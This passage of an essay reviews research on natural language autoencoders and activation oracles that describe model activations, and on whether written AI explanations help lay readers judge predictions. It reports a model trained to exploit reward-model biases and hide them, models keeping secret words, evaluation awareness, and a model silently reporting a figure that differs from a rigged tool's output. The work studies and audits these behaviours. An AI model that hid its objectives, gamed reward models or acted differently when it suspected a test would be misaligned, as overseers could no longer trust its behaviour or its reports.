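The rebuilt activations are fairly close to the originals. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, and each of these NLAs reads only one layer of its target, but the descriptions are specific enough to tell activations apart. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method and whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

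The descriptions also seem unlikely to rely on a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only a little each time. It dropped much more when they rewrote the descriptions to be coherent, removing claims that contradicted each other. They attribute the larger drop to lost information. But if the contradictory claims helped the reconstructor, some of that help came from false claims.

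The third premise is wrong as a general rule. For example, a target might have only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about cats. Suppose the verbalizer describes every dog text as "about cats" and every cat text as "about dogs", and the reconstructor learns to turn "about cats" into (1, 0) and "about dogs" into (0, 1). The loss is then zero, the FVE is 1, and the words carry no secret code, but every description is false. The reconstructor can learn to rebuild an activation from any description that distinguishes it from the others, whether or not the description is true.

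Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that reconstructing an activation from its description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Their central criticism is that this does not show the description is correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) accordingly judges faithfulness one claim at a time, by whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

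Even a true description of an activation may leave out what the model does with it. Šekrst and Geld compare NLAs with an earlier experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a feature for Texas, replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". That experiment could have proved the explanation wrong because it tested the model's behaviour, whereas reconstruction only compares one activation with another.

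The dog and cat example shows only that descriptions can be false even when they get a perfect score. Finding out how often real descriptions are false requires experiments.

### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims about the text the target had been reading, because anyone can check those against the text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from each description and judge them. In a typical confabulation, the theme was right but a detail was invented. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

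Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. A later replication of the method gives the share of true claims for Claude Opus 4.6 as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The text of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper supports this order but gives no percentages, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures. If the figures are right, about one in three claims about themes is still false.

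Repetition is another clue to whether a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the final description's claims also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. The ten descriptions are not independent evidence, though, because the same verbalizer generated them all from neighbouring activations and could make the same mistake each time.

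The reconstructor helps only a little in finding false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for judging a single claim. During reinforcement learning, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

Suppose a school showed teachers such descriptions beside a tutoring chatbot's replies, and one read, "The assistant suspects that the student copied from a classmate named Daniel." The teacher could search the chat and find that nobody had mentioned a Daniel. But she could not check whether the chatbot suspected anything, which is the part she would care about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' error rates are for claims about the text, and they don't directly measure how often claims of suspicion, planning or belief are wrong.

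A newer version of the method, described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), produces substantially more accurate descriptions with fewer false claims. It adds a short final phase of training in which a language model rewards claims it can verify and penalizes those it can show to be false. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The language model can only correct claims it can check, so a reader might see an accurate account of a conversation followed by an invented thought, and trust the thought more because the rest was right.

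### What happens when training starts from falsehoods

The replication tested the third premise directly, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one NLA normally. For a second, they asked Claude to identify the important features of each snippet and then write related statements that were completely false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The rest of the training was the same.

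Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the claims in each NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for partly true ones:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made this NLA slightly more truthful and the normal one less truthful.

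One likely reason is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a few correct words. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything false. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the real topic in a way the reconstructor could learn, as in the dogs and cats example.

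In another experiment, every summary included the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes cannot help to tell activations apart, and it uses up space. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a bias that carries no information, but it puts little pressure on the model to drop a false statement that carries some.

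This test used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that the original researchers had used for it, and a language model judged the claims. A claim counted as "plausible" if it was true of the text, whether or not it was true of the model's computation. Even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be, so a false start might affect a larger model less. The comparison is also evidence against using FVE as a measure of truth, because the NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the small model's (0.61 against 0.70) but its claims were true much more often.

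### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

The descriptions still have some value despite these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several results that would be hard to explain if the verbalizer produced only plausible fiction.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. An oracle could have helped only if someone had thought to ask it whether the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker.

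Researchers also edited descriptions and watched how the model's output changed. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations, and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the poems came out garbled.

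The push may only have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, the resulting push made odd answers more common than a random push did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model might respond the same way if the activation held its instructions or a tendency towards some output. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

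Edits of this kind mainly show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence written by a person into a change in the model's activations with roughly the intended effect. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's own sentence was right, because steering the model towards "mouse" might work whether or not its activations had encoded "rabbit" as an upcoming word.

The auditing task is closer to how researchers use NLAs in practice. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. It had learned to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. A language-model agent had to work out the common motive behind these behaviors. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded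 in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

The agents could tolerate false leads because they could question the target and test each idea. The NLA helped them find the motive that connected the odd behaviours, but not noticeably more of the behaviours themselves. Its success also depended on which layer it was trained on. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that the model was exploiting known biases.

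Two other groups have found that descriptions contain information the target model doesn't state. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how models' activations differed after they learned to keep a secret word, and recovered the word for most of the models. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. It did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for nearly all of the 32 question phrasings they tried.

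Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their scores during training, and all the scores improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for the period of a book and for the methods behind mathematical answers fell, though reconstruction kept improving. The score for showing that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer hardly changed. An auditor who chose the version with the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a less useful one.

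### Why a 20% flag rate is not a 20% belief

Safety tests are less informative if a model can detect them, because it may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had detected a test in transcripts where it never mentioned one. In each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies, generated an NLA description for each, and had a language model check whether any description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did.

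Anthropic reports flags for 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also changed as expected in further experiments. It rose when researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction linked to being tested, and fell when they pushed them away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 tests, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

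Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activation recorded only how artificial a prompt looked. The results show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that this difference is a belief about being tested.

Even if the suspicion in the descriptions reflects a belief, a rate of 20% tells readers how many transcripts it appeared in, not how strong it was. The model might be certain in a fifth of the transcripts and have no suspicion in the rest, or it might be slightly suspicious in all of them, with sampled descriptions mentioning it only a fifth of the time.

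The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose each description has the same small chance *q* of mentioning a test, independently of the others. With *n* descriptions, the chance of a flag is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For 50 descriptions and a 20% flag rate, *q* is about 0.45%. If the researchers had sampled a different number of tokens from the same transcripts, they would have got a very different figure:

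| Tokens sampled | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 200 | 59% |

(Descriptions from one transcript are not really independent, so the true figures would differ, but the rate would still rise with the number of tokens.)

Some flags are also wrong. The NLA flagged two of 50 ordinary programming transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens missed those sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rate only to compare conditions. It is fair to tell a lay reader that the NLA flagged more transcripts in this test than in ordinary use, but not that the model was 20% sure it was being tested.

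### Asking an oracle how sure it is

A user who doubts an oracle's answer might ask how confident it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared asking the oracle with four other ways of measuring its confidence. The paper tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The table gives each method's calibration error and its AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance.

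| How the confidence is produced | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| The oracle's probability for the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| The oracle's probability for the word it wrote | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| The oracle's probabilities for a list of 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

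The confidence score that an oracle writes is not a reliable sign of whether its answer is correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were correct. Another reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. For a model hiding the word "blue", it reported 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Asking the same questions 20 times instead gave the correct answer a confidence of 75% and the incorrect one 10%.

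Giving the oracle a list of possible answers helps most. It raised the share of correct answers from 22–43% to 53–65%. In free text, most wrong answers were words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. When Torrielli and colleagues made the oracle choose from the list in those same cases, it picked the right word a third to a half of the time, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its free-text answers.

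Someone looking for an unknown motive has no list of possible answers to choose from, and a list that omits the true answer guarantees a wrong choice. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among repeated answers, mainly to decide which answers to check first. A display for lay users could accurately show "18 of 20 answers agreed", but it should not show "90% certain" without evidence from similar questions.

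### Concepts that an oracle never mentions

A missing answer can be as misleading as a false one. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models each hiding one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf".

In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, gave the exact hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf", and the one trained on a "moon" model tended to miss "moon".

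A probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, though it might have been recognising the particular model rather than the word. In a second test, Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training from some of its middle layers, and the hidden word became more likely in its answers again. They conclude that the word was present inside the oracle and that training had suppressed it before it reached the output. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example and never part of the right answer.

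The experiment used five words and one model with 8 billion parameters. The effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret than for those that gave hints, because all the oracles did worse on the models that refused. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with secrets that nobody planted, or whether NLAs have similar blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), cannot be put into words.

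### What a lay reader would still need

The experiments above tested these tools with researchers, auditing agents and language-model judges. They did not test whether a teacher, a patient or a regulator would understand a description or make a better decision after reading it.

Interpreting NLA descriptions can take considerable skill, as one case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows. The model had to do a calculation whose answer was 491, using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Some NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore took them as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They then used another method, which traces how features contribute to an answer, and found that the model had worked out 491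 before calling the tool. A lay reader who saw only one description mentioning deception would probably have concluded that the model was lying.

To avoid that mistake, a lay reader would need at least the following:

- The original conversation beside the description, with a clear mark on every claim that the conversation cannot confirm.
- The number of neighbouring descriptions that make the same claim, and how somebody chose which tokens to describe. NLAs are too expensive to run on every token of a conversation much longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose.
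- How often the same kind of claim appears for ordinary conversations, where nothing is wrong.
- The result of a second test that doesn't depend on the description.

Most of this work needs a trained person, which makes an explanation that anyone can read somewhat less appealing. The announcement's title describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read such claims will treat a description as testimony, and will take one that mentions nothing wrong as proof that nothing is wrong. An oracle can miss "leaf" because it learned from a model hiding "leaf", which is a good reason not to treat an omission as proof.

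## Whether readable explanations improve judgement

Researchers have tested whether explanations of ordinary predictions help lay readers make better judgements, but they have not tested this for explanations of activations. People mostly like written explanations and feel they understand more, but their decisions improve much less often.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the invented student's teacher reads that the model estimates a 62% chance of failing, mainly because of missed submissions. A researcher could then measure four different things:

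| Outcome | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| The teacher likes the explanation | "Is this explanation convincing?" |
| She feels that she understands the model | "I understand how the model works", rated from 1 to 5 |
| She can predict the model | "Would the estimate fall if she had missed nothing?", marked against what the model does |
| She decides better | Whether she checks on students who would otherwise fail and leaves the others alone |

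Readers can rate a false explanation as highly as a true one when asked whether they like it or feel they understand it, because these questions have no right answer. Their predictions of the model's estimates can be checked, but a teacher who could predict every estimate might still not notice when the model is wrong about a student.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines overreliance as failing to correct a wrong AI prediction, and underreliance as failing to accept a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Overreliance is the more common mistake in experiments.

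### Stories that 93% of readers found convincing

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write short narratives, which they call XAIstories, from SHAP values and from counterfactuals. In one survey, 66 members of the public read stories about a model's predictions and judged them convincing interpretations in 93.2% of cases.

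The paper describes this as finding the stories "more convincing", but these readers saw no SHAP chart to compare them with, so the figure shows how readily people accept a story. In a separate survey that asked for a comparison, 79% of respondents found the stories easier to use than the charts.

Data scientists were less impressed. Of the 36 who took part, 91.7% expected the stories to make a general audience more confident of understanding a prediction, but only 38.9% said the stories made them more confident themselves. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong. In one sample story about a refused loan, the applicant lives in his own house, but the data list him as renting, and a reader would have to compare the two to notice.

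People can find an explanation convincing even when it is a guess. Martens and colleagues asked 82 people to write explanations of why a program had misclassified certain pictures, such as a lighthouse it took for a missile, and then to compare each explanation with one from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was told which part of the picture had changed the program's answer when blurred, people found its explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. When GPT-4 had to guess, the figure was 66.8%.

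Martens and colleagues also tested understanding. They asked 68 lay people questions about a credit-scoring model, with a story for half of the questions and a SHAP chart for the other half:

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how changing two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
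| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The 50-point gap is impressive, but the researchers had told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary, which must have made it easier to choose one. The gain was 16 points on the question about changing two features, which better tests whether people could predict the model.

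The respondents also decided whether they would grant each loan, as if they worked for a bank that accepted only highly creditworthy clients. Their decisions matched the model's 44.1% of the time, whether the explanation was a story or a chart. The survey shows that people can understand a model's reasons better without agreeing with it more. The researchers did not compare the decisions with the applicants' actual creditworthiness, so the survey can't show whether the stories led to better lending.

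### A feeling of understanding

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well they thought they understood how the model works and how much they trusted its prediction. The text raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

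Both gains are reliable as measurements of what people reported. Reported understanding rose for all seven charts, and the results barely changed when the researchers kept only the 75 people who had passed every attention and honesty check. An earlier version of the study, with 63 people and texts by the much older GPT-4o, found gains of 0.43 and 0.30.

However, the study did not test whether participants had understood anything, or whether the extra trust was deserved, which depends on whether the predictions were right. Truss and colleagues found that people whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to have a larger rise in trust. They accept that this could be because the texts helped people understand the charts, or because a logical-sounding text created an illusion of understanding.

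The texts also contained some promotional claims, because the prompt required GPT-5.6 Sol to include any accuracy improvements from the original studies. One text said that heatmaps like the one beside it had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Of the seven charts, that one had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points. It was also one of the hardest to read without a text, so the accuracy claim may not have caused the gain, but it makes the rise in trust harder to interpret.

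People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most on both ratings. Such texts are meant for these readers, who are probably also the least able to notice a mistake in one. Truss and colleagues recommend that developers in high-stakes settings also test comprehension, error detection and actual reliance.

### More agreement but no more accuracy

If a text makes people trust a model more, they will probably follow it more often. Suppose a teacher makes 100 pass-or-fail judgements with a model that is right 70 times:

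| | Prediction only | Prediction and text |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions she follows | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong predictions she follows | 15 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| All predictions she follows | 71 | 85 |
| Her correct judgements | 56 + 15 = 71 | 63 + 8 = 71 |

The text made her follow the model 14 more times, seven times when it was right and seven when it was wrong, so she gained nothing. In general, if the model is right with frequency *a*, and a person follows a share *c* of its right predictions and a share *w* of its wrong ones, then on two-way decisions

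$$\text{accuracy} = a\,c + (1 - a)(1 - w)$$

The difference *c* − *w* measures how well the person tells right predictions from wrong ones. In the example, it falls from 30 points (80% − 50%) to 17 points (90% − 73%), although her accuracy stays the same.

The model's accuracy also matters. If the model were right 90 times in 100 and the text changed *c* and *w* by the same amounts, the teacher's accuracy would rise by almost seven points, but she would still be worse at spotting the model's mistakes. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it has only made people more likely to follow the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this objection to a group of studies in which explanations improved performance, because the model in those studies was much better at the task than the people.

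*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* directly tests written explanations. The researchers paid 320 people to make 20 judgements each, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it.

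The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the model (*p* = 0.03). The neutral style produced the clearest increase. Extreme persuasion worked less well, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing, and it also slowed their decisions.

The researchers then looked at why more agreement had not led to more accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. People who also saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. This matches the invented teacher's pattern, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

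The share of people who beat the model was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23% to 24% with persuasive ones. These differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o predicted about two-thirds of the student outcomes and about three-quarters of the incomes correctly, so people had plenty of mistakes to find.

Other experiments have found similar patterns with other kinds of explanation:

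- *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which the model was about as accurate as the people. Explanations led to better decisions when the model was right and worse ones when it was wrong, with no overall gain.
- In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who also saw predicted outcomes overrode fewer of the model's wrong recommendations. Their accuracy hardly changed, and ranged from 65.5% to 66.9% across the three conditions. The paper calls these results preliminary.
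- Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, gave three experienced doctors a language model's explanations of how patients' complaints fitted a diagnosis. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

The reanalysis shows that people lost little accuracy by following the model too often and more by following it in the wrong cases. A general warning to trust the model less would therefore not have helped much, because people still would not have known which predictions to doubt.

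### Text about the wrong week

Explanations that contain no useful information, which psychologists call placebic, can still reassure people. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. This finding is about satisfaction and doesn't show whether placebic explanations also affect judgement.

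Lukassen and colleagues tested this with language models as the judges. Their predictive model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP values into narratives, and the same two language models then made all 2,730 judgements, standing in for non-expert readers. No people took part. The table shows how often the language models' judgements were correct:

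| Task for the language models | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

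None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. Three slightly favour the narratives, and the estimates are imprecise, so the narratives may still help these language-model judges modestly.

In the placebo test, some judges received a narrative about a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, the language models' average confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text was about. The averages are consistent with this, but only the rise with the right narrative is clearly significant. The rise with the wrong one just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051), and the study was too small to rule out a real difference between the two narratives' effects.

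The most worrying result came from the corrupted data, where the language-model judges recognised 30% of the forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and 15% with one. The researchers had altered the record of past electricity use to show low values in cold weeks and high ones in warm weeks, which did not fit the season. They then reran the model and had the narratives written from the new SHAP values. These narratives accurately described what the model had done with the bad data, but they made it seem sensible.

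The narratives made the judges more willing to accept normal forecasts too. Without narratives, the judges rated 95% of the normal forecasts and 70% of the corrupted ones as reliable, a gap of 25 points. With narratives, the figures were 98% and 85%, a gap of 13 points. If half the forecasts were corrupted, the narratives would lower the judges' overall accuracy from about 63% to 57%. If corruption were rare, the narratives would slightly raise their accuracy, and a developer who tested the system only on ordinary weeks would see no problem.

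Language models may respond to text differently from people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily reassured, but did not test this. A person who paid the household's bills might instead notice that the January figures were far too low. The results are still a good reason to test explanations with human readers on cases where the model is wrong, because a faithfulness check would have passed the misleading narratives.

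### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that explanations can help, though the explanations it tested were pictures rather than text. Workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of electronic products and rejected the defective ones. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from the model, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of where the model detected a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

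The main measure was balanced accuracy. For workers, this was the average of the share of defective products they rejected and the share of faultless products they passed. For radiologists, it was the average of the shares of X-rays with and without lesions that they classified correctly.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
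| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

Both improvements in balanced accuracy are statistically significant, but people achieved them differently. The factory workers became better at recognising the model's mistakes. They followed more of its correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates widened from 80 to 95 points. With the heatmap, 73% of them beat the model, and they took no longer than the others, about five seconds per image.

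With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the model's correct and incorrect predictions, and the gap between the two rates grew only from 30 to 33 points. Most of their improvement seems to have come from trusting a model that was usually right. They found 90.4% of lesions both with and without heatmaps, so the gain came from healthy X-rays. The share of these they classified correctly must have risen from about 68% to 77% to produce the reported averages. This benefits patients who would otherwise have needed follow-up tests, but the radiologists using heatmaps overruled only about half of the model's wrong predictions.

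*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) describes the same risk with another kind of explanation. Radiologists judged how likely lung nodules were to be malignant, with help from a model that could show typical examples and scores for a nodule's features. They did best with both explanations when the model was right, but when it was wrong, the explanations could convince them to accept its error. They saw only a CT image, without the patient's history, so they had less to check the model against than they would in a hospital.

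### A small study with a large gain

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, tested written explanations on a task most people have never tried. Twenty volunteers used a diagram of who trusts whom in an online community to work out how far one member would trust another. They answered 12 questions twice, once unaided and once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

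The unaided volunteers had no model prediction either, so the study can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of getting any help. The researchers hid the model's final answer to make people read the reasoning, but the steps probably pointed to it. Because the results are averaged over all the questions, they do not show what happened when the reasoning was wrong. The study suggests that a written explanation can teach people how to do an unfamiliar task, but it does not show that they became better at judging a model's predictions.

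The choice of comparison also matters in reviews of the whole field. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found that explanations had a significant positive effect on performance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often don't improve on predictions alone. Both findings can be true, because people who get a prediction with an explanation may well do better than people who get neither, even if the explanation adds nothing to the prediction. For a school that already shows teachers its model's scores, the relevant comparison is with predictions alone.

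### What separates the cases

Much of the difference between the studies seems to depend on whether readers can check the prediction, how much they know about the subject, and whether the explanation gives them new information.

| Explanation | What it added | Could readers check the prediction? | Effect on judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap for factory workers | Where to look | Yes, against a faultless product | Better, even when the model was wrong |
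| Heatmap for radiologists | Where to look | Partly | Better overall, but they followed more wrong predictions |
| Reasoning about an online community | A method and most of an answer | Yes, by retracing the steps | Better than with no help |
| Narrative about grades or income | Very little | Hardly | No clear change in accuracy |
| Narrative about electricity use, with language models as judges | Very little | Partly, from the season | No clear gain, and worse with corrupted data |

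Confirming the reasons given for a prediction doesn't always show whether the prediction is right. When a heatmap marks a connector on a circuit board, the worker can compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board. If the connector is there and looks right, the model was probably wrong. The invented student's teacher can confirm just as easily that six submissions are missing, but this shows only that the model had the right data. The student may still pass, and the teacher can't check that today. An explanation made entirely of true facts can therefore leave her no better able to tell a right prediction from a wrong one, and confirming those facts may make her more confident in both.

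This is a serious problem for narratives about people, because most of them explain forecasts. Checking works best when the answer already exists and the explanation shows the reader where to find it.

Expertise helps readers use explanations, but it probably protects them most when the evidence is clear enough to contradict the model. A factory worker knows what a faulty component looks like, while most people recruited online have only a rough idea of who earns a high income. The radiologists were experts too, but the explanations sometimes led them to accept the model's errors. A shadow on an X-ray can remain ambiguous even to a specialist, and a heatmap over it may make it look more like a lesion.

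Written explanations most often fail to meet the condition of providing new information. In the experiment on grades and income, readers already had the facts and the prediction, and the narrative joined them into an argument. Lukassen and colleagues' language-model judges already had the SHAP values that the narratives described, so even a perfect paraphrase could have helped only if the judges had trouble reading the numbers. Lay readers do have that trouble. The stories by Martens and colleagues helped people answer questions about a credit model, probably because the stories replaced a chart that many participants could not read. A readable text can thus improve a person's understanding of a model without showing whether the model is right.

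Examples of similar past cases might help more, because they come with known outcomes, but the evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared them with explanations that highlight important features, on tasks that included predicting people's incomes. Highlighted features made people rely on the model more whether it was right or wrong. Examples helped people follow the model when it was right without losing accuracy when it was wrong, and people and the model together did better than either alone. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that features, examples or both together improved any form of reliance compared with advice given without an explanation.

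None of these experiments varied the three conditions one at a time. The factory study differs from the one on grades and income in many other ways, including its use of pictures, the accuracy of its model and its participants, who were doing their own jobs. A written sentence such as "check the connector on the left" might have helped the workers as much as the heatmap did, and a picture might not have helped people guessing incomes.

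The people in the experiment on grades judged strangers from a table, so they had no information that GPT-4o lacked. The invented student's teacher, however, may know that the student was in hospital for two weeks and has since caught up. An explanation that names missed submissions as the main reason could help her see that this reason no longer applies and that she should overrule the model. No study described above gave readers such private knowledge, so the experiments may underestimate how much explanations can help people who know the person being judged.

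## Designs that let the reader check the translation

A translation is checkable if its reader can find out, without more effort than the check is worth, whether a sentence matches its signal and whether the signal fits the case. Software can compare sentences with a SHAP table, but often only someone who knows a student can judge whether the table fits that student. The invented student's teacher, for example, may know that she spent two weeks in hospital, but this helps only if the message shows that the missing work dates from those weeks.

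### When a check is worth making

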